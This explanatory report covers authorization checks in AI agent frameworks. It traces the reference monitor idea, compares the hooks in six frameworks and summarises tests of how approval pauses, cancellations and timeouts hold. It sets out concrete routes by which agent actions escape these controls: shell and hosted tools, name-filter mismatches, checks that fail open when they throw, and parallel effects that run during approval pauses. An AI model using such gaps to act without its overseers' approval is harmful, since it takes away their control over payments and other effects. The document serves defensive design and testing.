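# Non-Bypassable Authorization Checks in AI Agent Frameworks and the Trust They Place in the Runtime

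## What does it mean for an authorization check to be non-bypassable?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The agent framework is the program that runs the model in a loop, passes its requests to tools such as a database query or an email sender, and returns the results. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a function and gives its arguments. A tool call can cause an effect, which is a change or disclosure outside the agent, such as a payment, a deleted file or a message to a stranger. Developers often want to allow some effects only under certain conditions, so many frameworks offer hooks, points at which the framework runs the developer's code. An authorization check is code run at a hook that decides whether an effect may go ahead. The check is non-bypassable if every path to the effect passes through it.

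Agents have access to many tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. Some of what agents do with tools is hard to undo. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reports that agents in production already issue refunds, change cloud infrastructure and manage credentials.

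### One refund, step by step

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent with a refund tool. The tool uses a payment key, a secret string that the shop's payment company accepts as proof that a request comes from the shop. The shop's one rule is that refunds above 100 dollars need a manager's approval.

A customer asks for 240 dollars back on a broken lamp. The framework sends the model the conversation and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a tool call that names the refund function, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet, because a tool call is only text. The framework parses the call, finds the matching function and, just before running it, runs the shop's check at the hook. The check compares 240 with 100, looks for an approval on the order, finds none and returns "deny". The framework then drops the call and sends the model a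 message that the refund needs approval. If a manager had approved the refund, the check would have returned "allow" and the framework would have run the function. The function would then have sent the payment company a request with the payment key attached, and the resulting transfer would have been the effect.

Security engineers distinguish a decision point, which determines whether an action is allowed, from an enforcement point, which blocks or allows the action based on that decision. In the shop example, the code that compares 240 with 100 is the decision point. The enforcement point is the part of the framework that then runs or skips the refund function. The two can run in the same process or on different machines. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* makes a related distinction between the specification of who may do what and the mechanism that enforces it.

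Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should authorize each tool call when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential handed over at the start. For example, the payment key works for a refund of any size, so having the key doesn't mean the agent is authorized to make the 240-dollar refund.

### The reference monitor

The underlying idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel on the problem. The panel was concerned about malicious users with legitimate accounts who program the machine to get at other people's data. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against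 a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the allowed operations in the cells.

Anderson required any implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The need to prevent tampering is obvious. Anderson pointed out a less obvious consequence of requiring the check to run every time. If a designer suspends it for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. Suppose the shop runs a nightly script that issues refunds with the same payment key and never calls the hook. By Anderson's reasoning, the script belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure or dishonesty would break the security claim, and somebody has to guard and inspect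 it as carefully as the check. The mechanism must also be small, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works in all cases or whether it always runs.

The Honeywell 635, a machine of the time, met none of these requirements. It confined each user's program to its own area of memory with a hardware register. But programs needed the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and GCOS III ran mostly in a privileged state with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. If the operating system is instead counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Anderson thought that similar criticism applied to every commercial system then on sale. Agent frameworks can have the same problem. If a framework runs the hook for the model's tool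 calls but skips it for some of its own internal operations, then either the check is not always invoked or the whole framework has to be counted as the check.

The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), explicitly extends the requirement to operating-system services that act on a user's behalf. It also separates the record of a user's permissions, which even when perfect cannot confine a program by itself, from the control that confines a running program to those permissions.

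Anderson was more hopeful about narrow systems. A database query system could be made reasonably secure even on existing machines, provided that its users could only issue query commands, not write programs, and that nobody had planted a backdoor in the underlying software. An agent whose only tool issues refunds is in a roughly similar position, while one that can run arbitrary commands is much closer to the malicious programmer who worried the panel.

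### Every access, including the awkward ones

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave constant invocation its usual name, complete mediation, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that "every access to every object must be checked for authority" (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. It also calls for caution about storing the results of checks, because if someone's authority changes, the system has to update every stored result that depended on it.

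Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a system refuse access unless it has been explicitly permitted. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which people quickly report, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow improper access, which goes unnoticed. Engineers now say that a check "fails closed" if an error or timeout in the check blocks the action, and "fails open" if the action goes ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise keeping the design small, because ordinary use does not reveal improper access paths and someone has to look for them by reading the code line by line.

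The same point limits what testing can show. Every team of hired attackers that Anderson knew of had broken its target system, but he observed that if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

### Non-bypassability, self-protection and domain separation

The Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, divides the subject slightly differently. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards, and similar devices* (2021) defines three properties as evaluators of such devices apply them. Non-bypassability means the security functions always run and nobody can circumvent them. Self-protection means they can withstand outside manipulation that would change how they work. Domain separation means the product keeps its security functions and each untrusted program in separate areas,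 so that no program can run in another's area or tamper with its resources.

If any one of these is missing, the other two lose most of their value. Suppose the framework runs the shop's check before every refund, but the agent also has a tool that can write to the file containing the 100-dollar limit. After a tool call raises the limit to 10,000, the check still runs every time but permits almost any refund. Or suppose nobody can alter the check, but a second function, for goodwill payments, moves money with the same key and has no hook, so the check never runs on those payments.

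Domain separation makes it possible to prove the other two with reasonable effort. If the check, the refund function and a dozen third-party libraries share one process's memory, any of the libraries could overwrite the check or contact the payment company directly, so a developer who wants to rule this out has to examine all of them. Separate processes leave few enough paths for a person to examine. So do trusted execution environments, which are processor features that isolate code from the rest of the machine. Separation alone is not enough, though, because an isolated service that pays whatever refund the agent requests provides no control.

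Joint Interpretation Library guidance requires a developer to show non-bypassability by ruling out undocumented paths, listing the documented interfaces, and explaining why each one offers no way around the security functions. The shop's list would have to include the goodwill function. The guidance also treats a leak of secret information as a form of bypass, because anyone who obtains the payment key can issue refunds from another computer without the check running. During start-up, it allows no function to be available before the parts that protect it are active, so the shop must attach the hook before offering the refund tool to the model.

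For the most part, these properties have no interface that an evaluator can observe directly. Version 2 of the Common Criteria nevertheless classed two of them as functional requirements, and a product that met both, along with suitable requirements on its internal structure, could claim a reference monitor in the traditional sense. Version 3 moved them into a description of the product's architecture, where the developer must demonstrate that they hold. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), a draft revision of the standard, keeps the architecture description.

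### A formal statement

Treat one run of the agent as a sequence of events σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on. Two kinds of event matter. In *decision(k, f, v, s, allow)*, the check permits call number *k* to run function *f* with arguments *v*, having consulted policy state *s*: the rule itself, the approvals on file, and anything else the answer depended on. In *effect(k, f, v)*, the effect of that call takes place. Each number *k* belongs to at most one effect. Let *C* be the set of effects that the policy covers. The check is non-bypassable if the following holds:

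> For every execution σ and every position *j*, if σⱼ = *effect(k, f, v)* and this effect is in *C*, then some position *i* < *j* has σᵢ = *decision(k, f, v, s, allow)*, and *s* is still in force at *j*.

In words, an "allow" decision precedes each covered effect, for that same effect, with the same arguments, under a policy state that still holds. Every phrase excludes a particular failure:

- "Precedes" excludes a check that runs after the payment and merely logs it.
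- "That same effect" excludes a retry that pays the customer twice on one approval.
- "The same arguments" excludes a refund that the check approved at 80 dollars and that some later piece of code turned into 800.
- "Still holds" excludes a payment on an approval that the manager has since withdrawn.

That last condition is hard to meet literally, because a manager can withdraw approval while the request is travelling to the payment company. A practical version has to specify when the approval must be in force, which is usually when the enforcement point releases the request.

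Refunds below 100 dollars belong in the set *C* even though they need no approval, because only the check can establish that a given refund is below 100 dollars.

Because the claim covers every execution, a single violation refutes it, and testing any number of runs without finding one does not prove it. An agent that never refunds anything satisfies the claim, and so does a check that always answers "allow", because the claim concerns only mediation, not whether the agent is useful or the check decides well.

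### Faramesh's version

Fatmi gives a formal version written for agents. Faramesh is a design for what Fatmi calls an Action Authorization Boundary, a mandatory decision between the agent's reasoning and its effects. The design first converts a proposed action into a standard form *A*, so that differently worded requests for the same thing become identical. A function *B* then takes *A*, the policies *P* and the system state *S*, and returns PERMIT, DEFER (wait, for instance for a human) or DENY. The invariant under the heading of non-bypassability is:

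> Exec(A) ⇒ B(A, P, S) has been evaluated.

This invariant still holds if *B* returns DENY and the action runs anyway, because *B* has been evaluated. Elsewhere Fatmi states a stronger condition, that *A* executes if and only if *B* returns PERMIT, which rules out running a denied action. In what Fatmi calls shadow mode, the system evaluates and records each decision without enforcing it, so a 240-dollar refund that goes through after a DENY satisfies the invariant but violates the stronger condition. Neither condition includes time, so neither excludes a stale approval. The Faramesh prototype does exclude stale approvals, by issuing a signed permit tied to one action, one policy version and one snapshot of the state.

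Fatmi adds that any execution path that avoids authorization is "non-conformant", but this definition does not prevent such paths. If the shop's goodwill function moves money without a check, the shop's system does not conform to Faramesh, but the money still moves. Fatmi acknowledges this limit in the stated assumptions, which include that the endpoints carrying out actions obey the decisions and that developers have placed the boundary correctly on all execution paths. The second assumption is very nearly the same as assuming that the check is non-bypassable.

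In the prototype, the executor, the program that performs the action, prevents bypasses by rejecting any request without a valid permit. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. Fatmi also measures "coverage", defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit. A claim about every execution requires a coverage of exactly 1, but Fatmi reports 0.9993 in normal operation and attributes the gap to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 executed without a valid permit. The figure may also count rejected requests, which would be harmless, but the definition does not say so.

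### Installed, invoked, obeyed, right

People who say that an agent "has an authorization check" may mean any of four things.

1. The hook is installed: the developer has attached the check, and the framework's configuration includes it.
2. The hook is invoked: the framework runs the check before every covered effect.
3. Its answer is obeyed: a "deny" stops the effect, a crash or time-out counts as "deny", and what the framework releases is exactly what the check approved.
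4. Its answer is right: the policy expresses what the shop wants, and the check applies it correctly.

Evidence for one of these properties is easy to mistake for evidence for the next. A configuration file shows that the check is installed. A log of decisions suggests that it is invoked, but the log can only contain calls that reached the check, so the goodwill payments would be missing. Faramesh's weaker invariant amounts to invocation, and its stronger condition adds obedience.

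An authorization check is non-bypassable if it is installed, invoked and obeyed. Whether it makes the right decision is a separate and in some ways harder problem. Suppose the agent pays out the 240 dollars as three refunds of 80. The check runs three times, correctly finds each amount below 100, and the framework obeys it each time. The agent hasn't bypassed the check, but the shop has still lost the protection it wanted. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such accumulated actions among the main unsolved gaps in agent authorization. Even a flawless mediator would also fail to detect that the lamp was never broken.

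A rule in the prompt achieves none of the four. The shop could write in the agent's standing instructions that it must never refund more than 100 dollars without approval. The instruction is worth having because the model would probably comply most of the time. But it is text that the model receives as input, and it changes only how likely the model is to produce a given tool call. It installs no hook, so when a call for 240 dollars arrives, the framework has nothing to invoke, and there is no separate answer that it could obey or that could be right. Fatmi likewise argues that prompt constraints in general operate upstream of execution and cannot enforce a refusal once the proposal has gone through.

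The prompt also fails Anderson's requirement that the check be tamperproof. The model receives the shop's instruction in the same stream of text as the customer's messages and any documents the agent has retrieved, and those messages and documents can also contain instructions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent reads for information and to which strangers can send commands.

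A language model can also make the authorization decision. A hook could send each proposed refund to a second model and wait for a yes or no. If the framework always runs that hook and always acts on the reply, the check is as non-bypassable as one that compares the refund amount with 100. The second model might still make bad decisions, but that would be a problem with the check's correctness.

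## Where do agent frameworks place the check, and which actions can miss it?

Most agent frameworks put their hook just before the function runs, where the shop put its check. They differ in which tools pass through the hook and in what happens when the check crashes. These differences largely determine whether an installed check runs and whether the framework obeys it.

### The hooks of six frameworks

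Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic documents a hook named PreToolUse, which runs a check after the model fills in a tool's arguments and before Claude Code processes the call. The check can be a script, a web service, a tool on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, or another model. It can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or defer it, which pauses the run until another program supplies an answer. It can also rewrite the arguments. Claude Code runs multiple checks on the same call in parallel, and a single "deny" overrides every other answer. If a check exits normally and prints nothing, Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules to the call.

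OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, attaches the check to individual tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes tool guardrails, functions that run before each call to their tool and can allow the call, reject it with a message to the model, or throw an error that halts the run. The SDK also has input guardrails, which examine the user's opening message and which a developer could easily mistake for authorization checks. By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent, so the agent may already have used its tools when the guardrail triggers.

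Strands Agents is a similar library. In its *Interventions*, the developer's handler runs before each tool execution and returns one of five answers: proceed, deny, guide (cancel the call and tell the model what to change), confirm (pause for a person) or transform (alter the call).

Google's Agent Development Kit has two kinds of hook. A callback belongs to one agent, while a plugin belongs to the runner, which executes the agents, and applies to all of them. *Callbacks and Plugins*, an unofficial guide by codehalwell that cites the kit's source code, says plugins run before callbacks and can stop the remaining hooks from running. Google recommends plugins for security policies.

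LangChain uses middleware, code that wraps steps of the agent's loop, with a hook that wraps each tool call. skills.sh's *langchain-middleware* describes ready-made middleware that pauses for a person's approval before dangerous calls. codehalwell's *Chapter 8 — Middleware* explains that middleware comes with LangChain's function for creating agents, not with LangGraph, the runtime underneath. Developers who build directly on LangGraph have to supply the check some other way.

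In its Agent Framework, Microsoft offers tool approval, which submits tool invocations to a person.

| Framework and hook | When the check runs | What it can return | Tools it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: PreToolUse hook in Claude Code | Before Claude Code processes the call | Allow, deny, ask, defer; new arguments | Built-in and MCP tools whose names match the hook's filter |
| OpenAI: tool guardrail in the Agents SDK | Before the tool runs; a second type runs after it | Allow, reject with a message, throw an error | Function tools that carry the guardrail; no hosted tools and no built-in shell, computer or patch tools |
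| Strands Agents: intervention | Before each tool execution | Proceed, deny, guide, confirm, transform | Every tool the agent executes |
| codehalwell, on Google's kit: callback or plugin | Before the tool runs | Nothing, to proceed; a result, to replace the call | Callback: one agent's tools. Plugin: tools of every agent under the runner |
| skills.sh, on LangChain: approval middleware | Before the tool runs | Approve, edit the arguments, reject with feedback | Tools for which the developer has set a rule |
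| Microsoft: tool approval | At each invocation, before the model receives the result | A person's decision | Function, hosted and MCP tools, where the client invokes tools locally |

Several of these hooks can change a call as well as allow or block it, which makes it harder to guarantee that the tool runs with the arguments the check approved. Strands Agents runs handlers in the order the developer registered them, and each handler receives the changes made by earlier ones. If an authorization handler runs before a handler that changes the arguments, the tool runs with arguments that the authorization handler never approved. Strands Agents suggests putting fast checks such as authorization first, to save time on calls that will fail anyway, but that order is safe only if nothing after the check alters arguments such as the amount or recipient. Claude Code partly addresses this in its "auto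 mode", where a server reviews the model's calls. If a hook changes a call after the review, Claude Code can deny it, and the model can then submit the changed version for review.

### Actions that do not reach the hook

A hook on tool calls can stop only the calls that the framework itself carries out, and some tools run elsewhere. OpenAI's *Tools* lists web search, file search, a code interpreter and hosted MCP among those that run on OpenAI's own servers. If the shop connected its payment system as a hosted MCP server, a refund request would go from OpenAI's servers to the payment system, and no tool guardrail in the shop's process would run. OpenAI also offers a hosted shell, a container in which the model can run commands, and tells developers not to set approval options on it. They can instead disable the container's network access or limit it to listed domains. Microsoft's approval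 feature has a similar limit, because agents that run on a remote service take their configuration from that service.

Add-on products have the same limits. Arcjet, which sells policy checks for agents, acknowledges that its adapter for the OpenAI SDK does not cover hosted tools, MCP servers, agents used as tools, or computer and shell tools. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* shows that the JavaScript version wraps the function that invokes a function tool and the Python version adds a tool guardrail, so neither runs where OpenAI's own guardrails don't. The SDK emits events when tool runs start and end, but Arcjet notes that code listening to those events can only observe them.

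Other actions involve no tool call. In Claude Code, a user can mention a file with an @ sign, and the program inserts the file's contents while building the prompt, so a hook on the file-reading tool doesn't fire. A user who types the name of a skill (a packaged set of instructions) also bypasses a hook on the tool the model would have used to invoke it. Anthropic documents both gaps and provides other controls for them, including a rule that blocks particular files and a separate hook for typed commands. The gaps matter most when the policy is meant to keep data from reaching the model, and less when it guards against the model's mistakes, since a person has to start both actions.

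Direct calls by libraries are harder to list. After one approval, the function behind the tool can contact the payment company any number of times, and so can a library it uses or a background task it leaves running. None of the six hooks checks each of a function's effects separately. A developer who wants a check on each payment has to put that check next to the code that makes the payment.

Subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a job, may have their own tools and settings. In Claude Code, hooks from settings files and plugins also run inside subagents, and the hook's input identifies which subagent made the call. But a hook that a developer defines in a subagent's own file runs only while that subagent is running, so it doesn't check the main agent's calls. In Google's kit, a callback on one agent applies only to that agent, which is one reason to prefer a plugin for a rule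 that all agents must follow.

In the OpenAI SDK, a tool guardrail applies to its tool whichever agent uses it. Input guardrails, however, run only for the first agent in a chain, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. A handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, looks like a tool call to the model but follows a separate path in the code. The Japanese edition of the guide, OpenAI's *ガードレール*, explains that tool guardrails therefore do not apply to handoffs. The SDK's method for turning an agent into a tool also has no guardrail option, although it does let developers require approval.

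New tools can also slip past an old list. A per-tool guardrail protects a new tool only after somebody attaches it. A filter on names has subtler problems, some of which Anthropic documents for Claude Code:

- The filter "mcp__memory" looks as though it covers every tool on a server named "memory", but it matches none of them, because the developer also has to add a wildcard.
- If a plugin supplies the server, its tools get longer names, and a filter written for the shorter ones never fires.
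- On a Windows machine without Git Bash, a Unix-style command program, Claude Code has no tool named Bash. Commands go through PowerShell, and a hook that names only Bash doesn't run.

In each case the configuration file contains a check that looks right. Strands Agents avoids the filter by running its handlers for every tool, but one of its examples refuses only the tools on a short list of blocked names. If somebody later adds a second deletion tool under another name, the handler will let it through. Running the check on every tool and refusing any name it does not recognise would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default.

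An earlier approval may no longer apply when a call is resumed or retried. Claude Code fires its hook again when somebody resumes a deferred call, so the check can consult the current policy. However, deferral works only in non-interactive runs, and only when the model makes one tool call at a time. If the model makes several at once, Claude Code ignores the deferral with a warning and continues under its ordinary permission rules. A developer who needs a firm refusal is better off using "deny".

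The OpenAI SDK records a request for approval, returns a saved state and lets the application resume the same run later. OpenAI says the application can store this state if review takes time. The manager might approve the lamp refund on Monday, and the application might resume on Thursday, after the customer has received the money in another way. Monday's approval would then permit a second payment unless the refund function looks up the order again before paying.

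Whether an authorization check covers retries depends on how the developer nests the code. LangChain's *ToolErrorMiddleware* tells developers to place the retry layer inside the error-handling layer, so the outer layer receives an exception only after the retries fail. By the same logic, an authorization check in the outer layer would run once while the inner layer tried the payment three times. If the first attempt reached the payment company but the reply was lost, the customer could receive the 240 dollars more than once. A check inside the retry layer runs on every attempt, but it also needs a way to recognise a repeat of the same refund.

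### Why one shell tool makes a list of tools incomplete

Anthropic gives an example of a hook that protects certain files, including ".env", where developers often keep secret keys. The script compares the file path in the tool's arguments with a list of protected names and blocks the edit if it finds a match. This works for the editing tools, whose arguments include a path. The shell tool's arguments contain a command instead, so even if the developer ran the same script before shell commands, it would find no path and would allow a command that overwrites ".env".

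The underlying problem is that the check applies to tools, while the policy covers effects. For a tool *t*, let *E(t)* be the set of effects it can cause, and let *C* again be the set of effects the policy covers. Checking a list of tools gives complete mediation only if the list includes every tool for which *E(t)* overlaps *C*. This is manageable with narrow tools, such as a refund tool that moves money or a search tool that sends queries. But *E(shell)* includes nearly everything the agent's user account can do on the machine, such as changing files, sending data over the network, starting other programs, and issuing refunds if the payment key is readable, so it overlaps almost any *C* a developer might choose. If the policy covers payments and the list contains only the refund tool, one shell tool makes the list incomplete.

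Adding the shell to the list restores the hook, but the check becomes much harder because it must predict what a command will do from its text. The agent might already have written a program to a file through an edit that the policy allows, and the command that runs the program may contain only the file's name. No general procedure can predict what an arbitrary program will do, so such a check must either block some harmless commands or miss some harmful ones.

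Claude Code's filter for shell commands breaks each command into parts and compares them with a pattern to decide whether to trigger a hook. If it can't determine what the command runs, it triggers the hook anyway. Anthropic still calls the filter best-effort and recommends enforcing hard rules with the permission system rather than a hook. Claude Code can also run a hook when a particular file changes, whichever program changed it. This catches changes made through shell commands, but the hook runs after the change and so can't prevent it.

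A developer can instead leave out the shell, or limit what it can reach, for example by cutting off its network access and keeping the payment key off the machine. OpenAI recommends separate filesystem, network and identity boundaries alongside checks on sensitive calls. These limits apply to a command's effects, so no one has to understand the command.

### When the check itself fails

Suppose a developer writes the shop's check so that it throws an exception whenever a refund needs approval. Throwing an exception exits the current function and passes an error to the code that called it. The developer tests the check with a $240 refund, it throws the exception, and the test passes.

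The shop then installs the check in a host program that is built to keep running when a plugin fails. The host catches any exception a handler throws, logs it and carries on. When a request for a 240-dollar refund arrives, the host calls the check, which correctly refuses the refund by throwing an exception. The host catches the exception. Because no handler has returned "deny", it then runs the refund function and the customer gets the money.

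Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, encountered this behaviour while designing a monitor for an agent's outgoing messages. The host swallowed exceptions so that a buggy plugin could not stop delivery, which meant that any stage that blocked a message by throwing an exception would fail open, letting the message through. In Metere's design, a stage instead blocks a message by returning an explicit "cancel", and a wrapper catches any exception from an enforcing stage and turns it into a "cancel" before the host can swallow it. One stage, which uses a language model to reword messages, still lets them through unreworded if the model is unavailable.

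Claude Code's scripts have a similar problem. A script blocks a call by exiting with code 2. Code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, counts by default as an error that doesn't block the call. Python exits with code 1 after an uncaught exception, so a Python check that tries to refuse a call by raising one doesn't block it, unless the check has also printed a valid "deny" or the developer has set Claude Code to block on failure.

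| What goes wrong | What happens by default | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code script is missing, or exits with a code other than 0 or 2 | The call usually goes ahead under the ordinary permission rules | Set "onFailure" to "block" |
| Claude Code web-service check is unreachable or returns an error status | The same | The same |
| Claude Code script or web-service check times out | The same | The same |
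| A callback in Anthropic's Agent SDK times out | The SDK blocks the call | No change needed |
| A Strands intervention handler throws | The whole invocation fails | Choose "deny" to refuse the operation, or "proceed" to let it continue |

A mistyped file path is enough to cause the first failure. Claude Code displays an error notice, and Anthropic advises developers to watch for it the first time a policy hook runs. The default response to a failed hook can also vary by machine. On Windows without Git Bash, some failed script hooks block the call even if the developer never set "onFailure". Installing Git Bash can make the same PowerShell check fail open, so a test on a machine without it may not show how the check behaves on a machine that has it. Setting "onFailure" explicitly removes the difference.

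Strands Agents recommends "deny" for security-critical handlers and "proceed" for ones such as logging, where keeping the agent available matters more. If the check fails closed and the shop's approval database is down for an hour, the agent can't make even a 20-dollar refund, because the check never finishes. For payments, failing closed is usually still the better choice, since the shop can issue a late refund but may not recover a mistaken one.

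A swallowed exception does less harm if the check is inside the tool function, because the exception then ends the function before it reaches the payment code. By default, the OpenAI SDK turns an error in a function tool into a message to the model, and LangChain's error middleware does much the same. In both cases the run continues without the payment being made. The model may try again with other arguments, but each new attempt has to pass the check.

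### One layer for 14 frameworks

Since each framework has its own hooks, a developer might prefer to add one check underneath all of them. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) provides such a check for nine Python frameworks, four JavaScript and TypeScript frameworks, and Go. The developer adds two lines of code that modify the client libraries the agent uses to call its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, AEGIS pauses the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service, the gateway. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and searches it for 22 patterns associated with attacks and data leaks. It then applies the developer's policies and either allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

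Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attack cases, including 11 database injections, 11 prompt injections and three cases that hid harmful text in deeply nested arguments. It blocked all 48. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that used an "or" condition. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, negligible beside the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

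These results are good evidence that running a check before every intercepted call is practical, but weaker evidence about how well AEGIS recognises attacks. Even if the 48 cases were a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6% at the 95% confidence level. The cases were actually curated from known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants.

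The tests provide almost no evidence about coverage, because they only measured what AEGIS did with calls it had intercepted. Testing coverage would require listing the ways an agent in each framework can cause an effect, then triggering each one to see whether it reaches the gateway. Yuan and colleagues report results by type of attack rather than by framework, so the 48 cases don't establish that interception works equally well in all 14 frameworks. They also exclude the main question from their threat model, where they state that AEGIS does not defend against tool or API calls made outside the modified client.

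The layer's position suggests three gaps. A tool hosted by the model provider may already have run by the time the response reaches the modified client. The shop's nightly refund script involves no model response, so AEGIS has nothing to intercept. If the agent runs a program it saved earlier, the gateway receives the command that starts the program but not the requests the program then makes.

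## Do the controls that frameworks ship hold when tested?

A control's documentation may omit what happens when an agent does several things at once. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured this for three controls that operators use to stop an agent: approval pauses, cancellation and timeouts. In an approval pause, the framework suspends a run until a person answers, as when the shop's manager has to approve the 240-dollar refund.

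### What operators expect

Khan wrote down the guarantee that these controls seem to offer as four clauses:

- B1 (approval): while a person is still deciding, none of the run's gated effects goes ahead.
- B2 (rejection): if the person says no, the effect does not happen at all.
- B3 (resume): stopping and resuming a run never makes an effect happen twice.
- B4 (cancellation and timeout): once the caller has learned that the run stopped, no further effect of that run takes place.

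An effect executes at its commit point, after which the tool can no longer take it back. For a refund, this is roughly when the payment company receives the request. A tool can therefore keep computing after a cancellation without breaking B4, as long as it causes no effect.

Khan infers these clauses from the names of the controls, documentation and practitioners' guides, and calls them an implied contract. No vendor promises them in a formal specification.

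### Tests without a model

Khan chose six frameworks that run parallel work in different ways. LangGraph and its JavaScript port run a workflow in steps, LlamaIndex Workflows reacts to events, Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages, and the OpenAI Agents SDK runs the tool calls that a model requests in one reply. CrewAI, which assigns roles and tasks to a group of agents, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to test.

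Each test was the smallest workflow that could break one clause. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, replaced real effects with log entries, and used plain functions or a scripted plan instead of a model. A new log entry during the pause meant that the framework had failed, regardless of which model a developer might later connect to it. Every result was the same in at least three environments.

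| Framework and version | Does a parallel effect run during an approval pause? | Does an earlier effect repeat on resume? | Does an effect land after cancellation? | Does an effect land after a reported timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread; no for async tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread; no for async tools | Yes |
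| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread; no for async tools | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but the caller hears of the timeout only after the effect |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for async tools | Yes |

### How an effect gets past a pause

The first column of results shows Khan's main finding. Suppose the shop builds its agent in LangGraph, where a workflow is a graph of functions called nodes. When a customer complains, the workflow splits into two branches. One asks the manager to approve the refund, and the other emails the customer to say the money is on its way.

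1. LangGraph starts both nodes in the same step, which LangChain, its developer, calls a super-step.
2. The refund node asks for approval and stops. LangGraph records that this node is waiting.
3. The email node has no pause of its own, so it carries on and sends the email.
4. The step ends. LangGraph saves its state and returns control to the shop's program, along with the question for the manager.
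5. The manager says no. The refund never happens, but the customer already has the email.

The manager could not have prevented this by answering faster, because the email went out before the question arrived. In every failing test, the parallel effect finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect went ahead in all 20 runs at each setting. In a separate demonstration, the effect was a real web request, which reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

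All five implementations that ship a gate before execution behaved this way. They count as four independent designs because LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph.

To find out exactly which effects escape, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight nodes, one approval pause and one to three effects. The outcome depended only on where an effect stood in relation to the pause:

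- All 577 effects in a parallel branch and the same step executed during the pause.
- None of the 331 effects in a parallel branch but a later step did.
- None of the 363 effects behind the gate did.

So LangGraph finishes the step it is in, starts no new one, and reliably holds whatever comes after the gate.

### Repeats, cancellations and timeouts

LangGraph also restarts a paused node from its beginning when the run resumes. If a node makes a payment and then asks for approval of something else, the payment happens twice. LangChain documents this and tells developers to put side effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat. It also recommends checking prices, stock and policy again after a long wait. The other three designs with a gate record completed work and don't repeat it.

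Whether cancellation works depends on the language and on whether the code is asynchronous, which a developer may not consider. In Python, cancelling an asynchronous function stops it, but the same logic on a worker thread keeps running and takes effect after the caller has learned of the cancellation. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code keeps running, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt it from outside. The OpenAI SDK avoids one version of the problem because it does not allow timeouts on synchronous tools, which it could not stop.

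### Do real models trigger the leak?

A model triggers the leak only if it calls a consequential tool and another tool in the same reply. Khan measured how often this happens on ten purpose-written tasks, with 100 runs of each. GPT-4o did it in 14% of the runs in which it called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 4%. Three other models almost never did it when Khan reached them through a shared service, but they also never combined two harmless lookups in 90 trials, so their low rate isn't evidence of caution. GPT-4o combined the lookups in 12 of 15 trials. When Khan reached one of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, through a different provider, it combined a consequential call with a harmless one in 8% of runs, and in 90% of runs on one clean-up task.

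Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times on the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. The effect executed during the pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek, a total of 215 out of 1,200. This happened every time a model combined the calls. When Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs, the effect executed early in 121 of 300 on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js. None executed early when Khan sent the same effects through SoundGate, a separate program that holds each one until somebody decides.

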